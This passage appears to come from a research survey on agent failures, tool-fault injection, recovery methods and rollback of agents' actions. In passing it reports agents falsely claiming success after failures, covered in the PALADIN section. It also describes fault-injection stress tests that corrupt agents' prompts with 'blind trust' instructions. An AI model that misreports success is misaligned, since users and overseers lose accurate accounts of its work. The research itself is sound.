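Repairing a failure adds steps in which something else can go wrong. *ReliabilityBench* compared two kinds of agent, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, recovered from 38 of 47 tool faults (81%) and made 1.2 extra calls per fault. Reflexion, which also has the model reflect on its failures before trying again, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%) and made 1.8 extra calls per fault. Reflexion may have encountered more faults because each extra call could produce another one. But each agent encountered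 only about 50 faults, so the difference in recovery could be due to chance.

### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

A model may also make more mistakes because its record already contains some. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and they tested it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

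The first tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so a constant error rate could not explain the result. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so carrying forward a wrong total did not count as a new mistake. This scoring separates self-conditioning from the cascades above.

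To find the cause of the decline, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any decline since the first turn had to come from the length of the record. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed nearly perfect in that condition, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Because the researchers planted the mistakes, this is good evidence that the mistakes caused the decline.

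Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but thinking before answering seemed to prevent it. Qwen3's thinking models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether none, some or all of their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern in their context. They also suggest that the models may approach each turn more independently because the context leaves out their reasoning from earlier turns.

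All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents that use thinking models may be less prone to self-conditioning, but keeping a running total is much simpler than repairing a program. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* tested newer models, but its results do not isolate self-conditioning, because the agents inherited both a bad state and a record of mistakes.

Self-conditioning would make long runs less successful than the independent model predicts. In an invented example, an agent's error rate is 5% per step until its first error and 10% afterwards, and it recovers from 55% of errors throughout. Its chance of completing 50 steps is 20%, compared with 32% if the error rate stayed at 5%. The example assumes that a repaired error raises the error rate as much as an unrepaired one. The experiment did not test this assumption, because its artificial histories contained wrong answers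 without any corrections. A visible repair might even help, since the agent could reuse the fix.

Sinha and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell models to recheck their total at every turn. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3's thinking models hardly benefited, and they sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. The other remedy, showing the model only its most recent turns, worked better. It suits a running total because the latest answer contains everything the model needs from the past. But an agent that lost its earlier turns might have no record of a payment it had already made.

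They also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment because they include failures where agents repeated themselves or misjudged their progress, which can have other causes.

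### How to test whether two faults interact

To test for an interaction, researchers need to run the same agent on the same tasks under four conditions: with neither fault, with fault A alone, with fault B alone, and with both. Let s₀, s_A, s_B and s_AB be the success rates in those conditions. If the damage simply adds up, the loss with both faults equals the sum of the two separate losses. The interaction is the difference between the measured result and that prediction:

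interaction = s_AB − s_A − s_B + s₀

A negative value means that the faults did more damage together than the separate losses predict.

Under the independent model, an agent has to survive each fault separately, so its expected success rate with both is s_A × s_B / s₀. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time with neither fault (s₀), 60% with only A (s_A) and 50% with only B (s_B). Subtracting both losses from 80% predicts a 30% success rate with both faults, while the independent model predicts 37.5%. A measured rate of 34% would be better than the first prediction but worse than the second, so researchers should choose which one to use before they see the results.

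An interaction is harder to measure than the effect of a single fault because it is calculated from four success rates instead of two, and chance affects each one. With success rates near 50% and 100 independent runs in each condition, the margin of error for the interaction is about 20 percentage points. Halving it takes 400 runs per condition, or 1,600 in total.

The choice of faults affects what a test of combined faults can show. In Chen and colleagues' tests, each of three faults reduced Sonnet 4.6's success rate to 0% on its own, so a second fault could not have lowered it further. Also, if the first fault ends the run, the second never occurs, and the condition with both faults only tests the first again.

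### When several tools fail at once

Backup tools can make failures interact strongly, because a backup hides the first failure until the backup fails too. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) compared three systems in 19 simulated scenarios: a fixed workflow, in which ordinary code chose each step and switched to a backup if a tool failed; a ReAct agent, in which a language model made every decision; and Bholani's own router.

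The router represents the tools as a network in which each connection has a weight. It uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the route with the lowest total weight. For a refund, that route is to look up the order, pay through Stripe and confirm by email. If a tool fails, the router sets the weight of its connections to infinity and calculates a new route from the current point. With Stripe and email both down, it would pay through another provider, Razorpay, and send a text message. It calls a language model when no route to the goal is left, or when a monitor flags a risk such as an unusually large refund.

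| System | Scenarios handled correctly | Language-model calls | Scenarios with a step silently dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | 19 | 9 | 0 |
| ReAct agent | 19 | 123 | 0 |
| Fixed workflow | 16 | 0 | 3 |

All three of the workflow's failures involved more than one broken tool. When only email failed during a refund, the workflow sent a text message instead. When email and text messaging both failed, it issued the refund and finished normally without telling the customer. Bholani did not test a failure of text messaging alone, but it should have had no effect, since the workflow tries email first. The customer was therefore left uninformed because the two faults occurred together.

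The other two failures are weaker evidence of an interaction. In one, Stripe failed along with both messaging tools. The workflow could replace Stripe, so its fault probably coincided with the messaging faults. In the second, the flight, hotel and confirmation services all failed during a travel booking, and the customer never received a confirmation. The workflow had coped when only the flight and hotel services failed. No scenario broke the confirmation service alone, so that fault may have been enough on its own.

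Bholani argues that developers cannot write a rule for every combination of failures. Eight tools that can each be working or broken have 256 possible states, whereas the router needs only one new calculation however many tools fail. He adds that checks at the end of a workflow would have the same problem, because they would have to list the combinations they cover. But a check on the outcome, such as whether a message reached the customer, would detect a missing message whatever the cause, without needing such a list. It would not find another way to send the message.

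Bholani simulated both the tools and the language model, so these results show how the control software behaves but not how well agents recover in practice. The ReAct agent's perfect score, for example, does not show that a real model would handle every case. The router also avoids a failed tool only if the failure is detected. If a tool returned a plausible but wrong price, its routing cost would stay the same and the router would keep using it.

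### Combined stresses and mixtures of faults

*ReliabilityBench* combines tool faults with reworded instructions. Its 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The instructions came in three versions, from the original wording to one with paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The tools either worked normally or failed on about 15–20% of calls. This design includes the four conditions needed to test whether rewording and tool faults interact: neither, each alone, and both together.

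The interaction between rewording and tool faults cannot be calculated from the published figures, because the success rate for runs with neither is unreliable. That rate was reported as 96.88% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 84.0% when the strongest rewording and tool faults were combined. But each combination had only 80 runs per model, and no whole number of successes out of 80 gives 96.88%. The figure matches 155 successes out of 160, so it may be an average that includes runs with tool faults.

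The benchmark also tested a mixture of tool faults. Agents succeeded in 96.25% of runs with the mixture, compared with 98.75% with timeouts alone, 97.5% with partial replies alone and 93.75% with rate limits alone. Its author suggests that mixed faults partly cancel each other out. A simpler explanation is that each faulty call received one fault drawn from the mixture, so agents met fewer rate limits than when rate limits were the only fault. The average of the three separate results is 96.7%, close to the mixture's 96.25%. The faults seem to have occurred together without interacting, and the gap between the mixture and rate limits alone was only two runs out of 80.

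*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (October 2026) tested two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, with a mixture of tool faults based on problems reported in 1,774 open-source projects. The models' average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10 with the faults. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one.

Some runs in this study could include several faults, but comparing their scores by the number of faults would not show whether the faults interact. About 91% of the faults in the mixture were permanent, so an agent that repeated a call could encounter the same fault again. An agent that persisted would also encounter more faults than one that gave up early, which would make persistence look harmful.

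Other designs combine faults but change something else at the same time. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults with a fixed probability at each tool step. At a probability of 0.3, a task with five tool steps has a 47% chance of meeting two or more faults, but the combination is random. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) tests three faults separately and in a mixture, but in the mixture it cuts each fault's probability to 55% of its usual value. If the mixture did less damage than expected, this could be because each fault was rarer. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) varies how many messages contain errors and how much of each message is wrong, so it combines amounts of error instead of kinds of fault.

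### Faults in teams of agents

Whether a fault spreads also depends on how a group of agents shares its work. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested three multi-agent systems with 15 types of fault, introduced by changing the agents' prompts, rewriting their outputs, or altering which messages reached which agents. Systems that worked in loops with feedback neutralised more than 40% of the faults that caused linear workflows to collapse. A loop gives agents another chance to catch an error before it reaches the final result, though the systems probably differed in other ways too.

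In *MAS-FIRE*, stronger models were not always more robust. They reasoned better about some faults, but they were more vulnerable to corrupted prompts because they followed instructions more strictly. The effect of a fault therefore depended on the model. According to Chen and colleagues, *MAS-FIRE* varies the system, the type of fault and the model, so its results do not show how one fault changes the effect of another.

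Two of its faults would make a good pair for the four-condition test. The first, "blind trust", adds an instruction telling an agent to accept everything another agent sends, which may do no harm as long as the other agent is right. The second replaces a true statement in an agent's output with a plausible false one, which a careful agent receiving it might catch. With both faults, the false statement could pass unchecked, and success might fall by much more than the sum of the losses from each fault alone.

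### Choosing which combinations to test

Researchers cannot test every combination. Fifteen types of fault make 105 pairs, and more than 32,000 combinations if any number can occur together. Engineers who test ordinary software face the same problem, and *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes two of their methods. FATE explores combinations of failures at the points where a program reads or writes data. Lineage-driven fault injection targets the dependencies whose loss is most likely to change the outcome. For Bholani's refund workflow, a tester using the second method could start from the message to the customer, see that it can be sent only by email or text, and break both.

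Such a method would need adjusting for language-model agents, because a model may find a route that nobody listed, or take a different one on each attempt. Researchers would need to repeat each condition and compare the records to see where the second fault changed the agent's behaviour. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that saves matching records of normal and faulted runs, but its users have to compare them by hand.

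## Training and helping agents to recover, and whether it works on new failures

Developers cannot test every combination of faults in advance, so an agent in use will meet failures that nobody prepared it for. A recovery method is therefore most useful if it also works on failures unlike those used to build it. Most published tests measure whether the method works on new tasks, which is easier because those tasks may contain familiar failures.

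### Three degrees of novelty

A new failure is least novel when it is another instance of a known type. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which generates tests to find failures that different tasks share, gives an example. One agent analyses data but never exports the CSV file the user wanted, and another queries a database but never exports the JSON file. Both finish the computation without delivering the result, so a lesson from one case should help with the other.

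A new type of failure needs a different repair. For example, an agent that has only learned to retry after timeouts needs another way to recover when it receives a plausible but wrong price.

The hardest case is a new environment that gives no error signal. For example, a booking site might discard every change unless the user presses a second button, and show no warning. The agent has to suspect a problem before it can fix it, and it has never seen what a successful change looks like on that site.

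Whether a failure counts as a new type depends on how finely researchers divide the known ones. A refused permission is a new instance of a known type if all tool errors are one type, but a new type if timeouts and refusals are separate. A practical test is whether the repair the agent already knows would still work. Retrying often fixes a timeout but almost never fixes a refusal, so it makes sense to treat them as different types.

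### Written reflections and the doubts about self-correction

Reflexion (2023) is an early method for learning from failed attempts. According to *Scaling Autonomous Agents via Automatic Reward Modeling And Planning* (2025), the agent turns the outcome of a task into written feedback and uses it later, without changing the model's weights. For example, an agent that bought a shirt in the wrong size might write "check the size before buying" and read this note on its next attempt.

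*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Reflexion with Qwen3.5-9B, a small 2026 model. The agent collected reflections on 50 tasks and then worked on 50 others. Its average reward on WebShop, where 1 is full success, rose from 0.186 to 0.295. The reflections therefore helped on new tasks, but the researchers split the tasks at random, not by type of failure, so the same types of failure could appear in both sets.

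In 2023 and 2024, researchers debated whether models could correct themselves without outside feedback. Reflexion learns from the outcome of a task, such as a failed purchase, but a model that only rereads its own answer has no such evidence. If it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, it may make a correct answer wrong as easily as it fixes a wrong one.

Interrupting an agent to prevent a failure can still make it less accurate. In *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), a critic model interrupted an agent when it predicted a failure. Qwen-3-8B answered 18.9% of GAIA questions correctly without interruptions, and between 8.9% and 14.5% with three versions of the intervention. The percentages imply only about 90 attempts per version, so the smallest drop may be due to chance. In one run on another benchmark, the agent immediately gave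 the right answer, the Cantonese slang term "Gweilo", but after three interruptions it changed its answer to Chinese characters, which the question had not asked for.

Models may also be able to correct more errors than they do. Woo and colleagues describe an experiment that moved a false claim, with its wording unchanged, from the model's own reasoning to another part of the conversation, such as a user message. The rate of explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points in maths and logic tasks. The models could evidently recognise many of these errors but tended not to correct them in their own reasoning.

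### Repair after a diagnosis

A diagnosis gives the agent more specific feedback than "the task failed". *AgentDebug* looks for the root cause of a failed run, classifies it using a taxonomy of memory, reflection, planning, action and system errors, and gives the agent corrective feedback. This raised task success by a relative 26% across ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop. A gain of that size would take an agent from 40% to about 50%. It is unclear from the abstract whether any of the failures were of a type not in the taxonomy.

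*DoVer* tests a diagnosis by editing a message or changing a plan at the suspected point of failure, then checking whether the outcome improves. On tasks derived from GAIA and AssistantBench, it turned 18–28% of failed attempts into successes. It also found that several different changes could each repair the same failed task, so an agent does not always need the one correct diagnosis. This approach could in principle work on a new type of failure, because it judges a repair by its result rather than by whether it matches a list. But it needs some way to recognise success, which may be missing when a failure is silent.

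Feedback helps most when it tells the agent what it can do instead. In another experiment that Woo and colleagues describe, telling one model which alternatives were allowed raised its successful repairs from 14 to 36 out of 50 tasks. But someone has to know the alternatives first, and for a new failure nobody may know them. A good repair also has to suit the agent that will carry it out. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) studies mismatches between the evaluator that selects a repair and the agent that executes it, using agents such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

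### Lessons retrieved from earlier failures

A scaffold can also store what worked and bring it back when a similar problem occurs. Ji and colleagues' system, Sentry, watches the agent's current action and its five most recent steps:

1. If the action is invalid, Sentry asks the agent to write it again in the required format.
2. If the agent is stuck, or its reasoning doesn't match what it has seen, Sentry labels the problem and retrieves up to five stored lessons with matching labels.
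3. It gives the agent these lessons together with general instructions for repair.
4. It checks the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent appears to have recovered.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on 50 tasks that were not used to create the initial lessons. Mind2Web Replay is a set of recorded web tasks in which the agent can retry after a wrong action. Its score is the share of required steps the agent completes.

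| Version | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay completion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.186 | 0.421 |
| Sentry with no stored lessons | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Sentry with a fixed set of lessons | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| Same lessons, also visible throughout the run | 0.296 | 0.599 |
| Sentry, adding lessons during the test | 0.495 | 0.729 |

The row with fixed lessons is the clearest evidence of transfer to new tasks, because in the last row Sentry could also learn from earlier test tasks. Sentry sorts problems with a fixed set of labels, and when no stored lesson shares a label, it uses the most recent lessons from the same broad category. Neither row tests new types of failure, and the study does not report results for problems whose type was absent from the stored lessons.

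Lessons can do harm when they don't apply. Showing the agent every lesson throughout the run lowered its scores. Ji and colleagues describe an agent that used ACE, a method that keeps an evolving list of advice in the agent's context. With ACE's recovery rules, the agent found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it. Removing the lessons about failures from ACE's list raised its WebShop reward from 0.335 to 0.391.

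To measure the effect of the guidance itself, the researchers copied 200 runs at the point where Sentry was about to intervene, then continued each run once with the guidance and once without it. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of the guided copies and 33.5% of the unguided copies. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, lower in 25 and the same in 101. Sentry's own verifier judged the recoveries, although human annotators agreed with such judgments 81.8% of the time.

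### Backtracking and search on the web

An agent that can return to an earlier page doesn't have to fix every mistake. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program tries several actions from the same state, estimates how promising each result is, and spends more attempts on the better branches. The agent can leave a bad branch without knowing what kind of error led there.

*ExACT* (2024) combines this search with reflection. After a task, it uses the search records to find the action that looks most mistaken and asks the model to compare what it expected with what happened. It stores these reflections in a database and retrieves the most relevant ones for later tasks. Reusing lessons on new tasks does not test whether they help with a new type of failure.

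The search seems better suited to new types of failure, provided that the model can recognise a poor result. If a site shows a false confirmation, the model may rate that branch highly and the search will follow it. Backtracking also requires restoring a saved state, which is possible only in some environments. In a case from *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, an agent put unsupported details into a draft and sent it, and could not take the message back later in the run.

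### Training on errors that agents make

Agent-R (2025) uses tree search to produce training data, not to choose actions during a task. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), Agent-R collects many complete runs and sorts them by their final reward. A run is bad if its reward is below one threshold and good if its reward is above a second, stricter threshold, which rises as training continues. Agent-R then turns the bad runs into examples that teach the model to revise its course and reach a good result. These examples come from errors that the search found in the training environments. It is unclear from the survey whether Agent-R was also tested on other types of error.

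GUI-Reflection (2025) adds reflection examples to recorded data without running the agent live. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that such data contains too many simple, immediately visible errors, such as invalid clicks. Agents' own errors often involve planning or misjudging progress, and may become visible only several steps later. In describing GUI-Reflection, Bu, Liu and colleagues do not say whether it was tested on types of error left out of its training data.

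Bu and colleagues presented a test and a training method at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The test, GUI-RobustEval, has 1,216 cases covering 11 types of error, drawn from failed OSWorld runs by 12 agents. Experts found the root cause of each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. In each case, a program replays the run up to and including the error, plus up to five more steps, and a new agent then has to finish the task.

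Recovery became harder as the error grew older. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 46.1% of tasks when it took over one step after the error and 33.5% after five steps. Recognising the error was not enough to recover from it. Working on its own, GPT 5.1 recognised 33.9% of errors and completed 16.5% of tasks one step after the error. When a separate model, Jedi-7B, located the items to click, the pair recognised about the same share of errors (34.6%) but completed 44.2% of tasks.

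Their training method, RoTS, grows a tree of runs for each task. On successful branches, it looks for fragile states where the agent often proposes a wrong action. Let rᵢ be the share of sampled actions at state i that a critic model judges correct, and let Vᵢ and Vₚ be the number of times the program has already explored from that state and from the one before it. The program selects the state with the highest value of

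fᵢ = (1 − rᵢ) + c√(ln(Vₚ + 1) / (Vᵢ + 1))

The first term favours states where errors are likely, and the second favours states the program has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between them. When a branch fails, another model locates the error and writes advice using evidence from neighbouring branches. An agent then tries to recover from that state. Successful steps from both kinds of branch become training examples.

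The next table compares four versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each trained on 100,000 examples. For the last three versions, a tenth of the examples contained reflections on errors.

| Training data | Tasks completed after an error | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, no reflections | 10.4% | 15.3% |
| Human demonstrations, reflections on human errors | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Human demonstrations, reflections on agents' errors | 19.5% | 18.8% |
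| RoTS data throughout | 22.1% | 21.4% |

Training on reflections about agents' errors helped a lot, while reflections about human errors helped very little. This suggests that the errors in training need to resemble those the agent will make. However, the two sets may also differ in quality and in the length of the recoveries they show, so the comparison does not isolate the type of error. When reflections made up 30% of the training data, success on OSWorld fell to 14.8%, which was lower than with no reflections at all.

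Bu and colleagues kept their 20,000 training tasks and the associated files separate from every test. They do not report leaving any of the 11 error types out of training to test recovery from it. The gains therefore show recovery on new tasks, but probably mostly from types of error seen in training.

Another way to make lessons last is to train a model on its own mistakes. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), this training raised Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on 165 GAIA tasks from 38.8% to 55.8% and worked better than keeping written reflections in the context. The lessons appear to come from the same 165 tasks, so this gain is not evidence that they help with new tasks.

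### Training on injected tool failures

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, made the most direct claim about new failures. They started with records of tool use, inserted failures such as timeouts and malformed replies, and had GPT-5 write a recovery for each. This produced more than 50,000 runs, of which about 80% contained a failure. The training objective is

L = L_SFT + λL_rec

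L_SFT is the usual penalty for failing to predict the text of a successful run. L_rec applies the same penalty to the recovery steps alone, and λ sets how much extra weight those steps get.

When an error occurs during a task, PALADIN also finds the closest match in a dictionary of more than 55 example failures and follows that example's recovery procedure. The table shows the share of failures each model recovered from. The middle column is for the trained model without the dictionary.

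| Model | Untrained | Trained, no dictionary | Trained, with dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

The gains are large, but GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results. The grading guidelines also listed the expected recovery strategies. A model trained on GPT-5's recoveries could score well partly because it had learned to recover in the style that GPT-5 grades highly.

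The evidence that recovery generalises to new failures is much weaker than Vuddanti and colleagues claim. They tested the models separately on errors that are not in the dictionary. However, they do not say that these errors fall outside the seven broad classes that organise both the dictionary and the training data, so some may be new instances of a known class. Across all four models, all but one of the results reported for this test also match the main results to a tenth of a point. Either the new errors made almost no difference to any model's results, or the paper reports the same measurements twice.

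The PALADIN paper reports that the system kept 95.2% of its recovery performance on tools it had not seen. The test used the same classes of error, so it shows transfer to new tools, not to new kinds of error. Most of the remaining errors involved tool-specific details, such as how a tool handles logins or divides results into pages.

The middle column better indicates what might happen with a new type of failure. Without the dictionary, recovery fell by 15 to 31 percentage points but stayed well above the untrained level, so the models had learned something in training that they could use without an example to copy. But PALADIN would still retrieve the closest example for a new type of failure, and following the wrong procedure could be worse than following none.

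### Stopping to ask a person

Some errors are beyond the agent's control. When a tool refuses access, for example, the right response in Woo and colleagues' tests is to stop and tell the user. Their software adds no guidance for errors such as a missing file, because these have no single correct response.

An agent can report an unfamiliar login page without knowing how to get past it, so stopping to ask for help is a promising response to new types of failure. It doesn't help with silent failures, because an agent that hasn't detected a failure won't ask. Asking after every error would also often interrupt the user unnecessarily, since desktop agents resolve about half of their errors themselves.

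Training can make agents more honest when they fail. After PALADIN's training, Llama 3.1 8B falsely claimed success after about 19% of failures, down from 82%. This result doesn't show whether the agent asks useful questions. Woo and colleagues score whether the agent stops and reports, but not whether a person's reply then helps it finish the task. Their tests also use only known kinds of error, each with a known correct response, so they don't show when an agent would ask about something else.

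### Whether general skills carry over better than rules

A recovery rule links a recognisable problem to a response, such as "after a timeout, retry". When a failure is new, either no rule matches or the wrong one does. Ji and colleagues found a wrong match in AgentGuard, a monitor with fixed rules. Its warning that a page had not changed helped an agent escape a search loop. In another task, the same warning appeared after the agent had correctly selected product options, which also didn't change the page. The agent left the page, lost its selections and bought the item without them.

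Two general skills should help with failures that no rule covers, because neither depends on recognising the type of problem. One is checking assumptions. The agents in the website and `sudo` runs made different mistakes, but each could have found its error by checking one assumption. The other is reconsidering the diagnosis when a repair fails. In Zhao and colleagues' study, agents used more steps after lock-in on repairing the wrong problem than on anything else.

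Several results support this argument indirectly:

- In ToolMaze, a general warning to check results greatly raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on silent temporary faults, without saying what the faults would be.
- Sentry improved on the unaided agent even with no stored lessons. Part of this gain came from catching invalid actions, so the general repair instructions deserve only some of the credit.
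- Random lessons seemed to help Sentry too. Average scores were about 29% below full Sentry with randomly chosen lessons, and about 38% below with none, which suggests that some lessons contain advice that is useful beyond their own type.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) gives an example of how a general skill can help an agent recover. In a simulated household, a model trained to imitate successful runs tried to put a cloth in a cabinet, got the reply "Nothing happens", and repeated the same action more than 30 times. A model trained to judge actions got the same reply in another task, repeated itself briefly, then worked out the cause and corrected its action. These are two selected runs on different tasks, so they don't measure how much the skill helps.

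Other evidence favours specific lessons. Sentry's scores were highest when the lessons matched the labelled problem. PALADIN recovered much less often without its dictionary, and reflections on agents' own errors helped far more than reflections on human errors. Agents in ReInBench recovered more often when a later error was the same type as one they had already repaired. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on household, shopping, tool-use and web tasks that people had confirmed were solvable.

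General checking can also do harm. The critic that spoiled the "Gweilo" answer was not looking for a particular type of error. Sentry's WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.136, below the unaided agent's, when it intervened without first checking whether the agent needed help. Telling an agent to verify its assumptions helps only if it can tell which ones are doubtful and has some way to test them.

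Most of the evidence for specific lessons comes from failures that resemble the stored or trained ones, where specific lessons should work better than general skills. General skills could still be more effective on new failures, and none of the experiments above compares the two on failure types that researchers deliberately held out.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could start with one open model and 12 types of failure, six from coding and six from web tasks. Before training, they would define the types and check that the right repair for one does not fix the others. They could invent some of the tools, so that the failures are less likely to be in the model's earlier training data. For example, a ticket system might accept an edit but undo it unless the agent then issues a "seal" command, which the tool's manual mentions.

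They would train three versions of the model on the same tasks, with equal amounts of text:

- The rules version learns a specific repair for each type of failure.
- The general version sees the same failures, but its examples show the agent stating an assumption, testing it, and choosing a new diagnosis if a repair fails.
- The control version sees only successful runs.

Each version would train on eight types of failure and leave out four. The researchers would repeat the training with a different four left out until every type had been both trained on and left out. Otherwise, a worse result on the left-out types might only mean that those types were harder.

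Every version would then continue from the same saved errors, several times each. The tests would cover new instances of the error types used in training, the types left out of training, and an unfamiliar environment that gives no error messages. They should also include tasks with nothing wrong, to show how often each version disrupts a run that was going well. A program would check the final state to decide whether the task was complete, so the result would not depend on a model that shares the training style. The researchers would separately score stopping to ask for help, and count it as correct only when the agent cannot finish alone.

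Let R be the success rate of the rules version and G that of the general version. The difference in how well they carry over is

carry-over advantage = (R_known − R_new) − (G_known − G_new)

Suppose the rules version succeeds on 80% of known failure types and 40% of new ones, while the general version succeeds on 70% and 55%. The rules version drops 40 points and the general version drops 15, so the general version's drop is 25 points smaller. But if the general version scored 45% and 35%, its drop would be 30 points smaller even though it did worse on both known and new types. The general version should therefore also have the higher success rate on new types before we conclude that it prepares agents better for them.

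With 50 runs for each of the 12 failure types in each condition, the carry-over advantage would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points from chance alone. The true uncertainty would be larger because 12 types are a small sample of the possible failures. Adding more types would reduce it more than rerunning the same ones.

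## Undoing an agent's actions: checkpoints, rollback and compensation

Returning to a state from before an error removes the error whatever its type, so the agent doesn't have to find the right repair. This makes undoing attractive for failures that nobody prepared for. It works well for files on the agent's own machine, but much less well for anything the agent has done elsewhere.

### One task and three mechanisms

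Suppose a company's agent has to pay an invoice. It adds the amount to an expenses file, marks the invoice as paid in the company's shared database, and sends €400 through a payment service. It then finds that it paid the wrong supplier.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state at one moment, which can include files, running programs and the conversation. A scaffold can resume from a checkpoint after a crash or roll back to it after a mistake. Compensation instead uses a new action to cancel the effect of an earlier one, such as requesting a refund for a purchase.

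| What the agent changed | Rollback to a checkpoint | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses file | Restores the old version exactly | Removes the amount, if the agent knows what it added |
| Shared database | Restores the old entry, but also erases colleagues' later changes | Marks the invoice as unpaid and leaves other entries alone |
| Payment | Has no effect | May recover the money, perhaps late or minus a fee |
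| Agent's conversation | Restores it, so the agent forgets what it did | Keeps the full record |

The case in the last row can get worse if the scaffold restores the conversation from before the payment, because the agent no longer knows that it paid and may pay again. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), Crab, a research system for saving and restoring agents' environments, guards against this by giving a restored agent cached replies so that it doesn't repeat completed actions. This helps after a crash if the payment was correct, but it doesn't recover money sent to the wrong supplier.

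### Restoring files and running programs together

Some scaffolds restore only part of the local state. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that SWE-agent and OpenHands reset the code repository with Git but do not restore running programs. A program that read a file before the rollback may keep using contents that are no longer on the disk. If a scaffold restores the program but not the files, the program may instead hold older contents than those on the disk.

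DeltaBox restores both files and program memory, and saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In the coding runs that Dong and colleagues measured, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the program memory. For files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of changes and puts an empty one on top, so it can roll back just by switching to an older set of layers. For programs, it keeps a frozen copy in memory and restores the program by starting a new copy from it.

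The paper compares it with two systems that save a whole virtual machine, E2B and CubeSandbox, and with the simple method of copying the files and rerunning every earlier command. Times are averages in milliseconds.

| System | Save a checkpoint | Restore it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 425 |
| CubeSandbox | 840 | 644 |
| Copy files and repeat commands | 313 | 14,221 |

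DeltaBox also saves its checkpoints while the agent is waiting for the model, so the agent loses no time. In replays of 12 tree searches by Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench tasks, saving and restoring added 1–2% to the running time with DeltaBox, compared with 64–104% with the two virtual-machine systems. According to Dong and colleagues, Crab inspects what the agent is doing to decide how much each checkpoint has to save, and a scaffold could combine the two methods.

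Fast restoration lets an agent try an approach and abandon it with little lost time. However, the study measured speed, not whether agents solved more tasks. The time savings also apply only inside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run, and the €400 payment lies outside it. *Planarian* (2026), a similar system, explicitly treats the sandbox as the boundary of local state.

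### The saga pattern

Database researchers met the same problem long before agents existed. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long operation into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each with a cancelling step C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. If step Tⱼ fails, the system cancels the completed steps in reverse order:

T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁

In the invoice task, a failed payment would trigger two cancelling steps, first marking the invoice as unpaid and then removing the amount from the expenses file. Putting the payment last is sensible because a failure in an earlier step then never requires a refund.

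*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the pattern to teams of agents. Its main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, with two flights, two hotels and a train. If the Cologne hotel turns out to be full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the outward flight, then replans the affected part of the trip.

A plain saga cancels earlier steps only when a step reports failure, so it would not react if a payment went through to the wrong supplier. SagaLLM therefore adds separate agents that check each result and can start the cancellations. These checks may be its most useful part, but they help only if the agents recognise the mistake.

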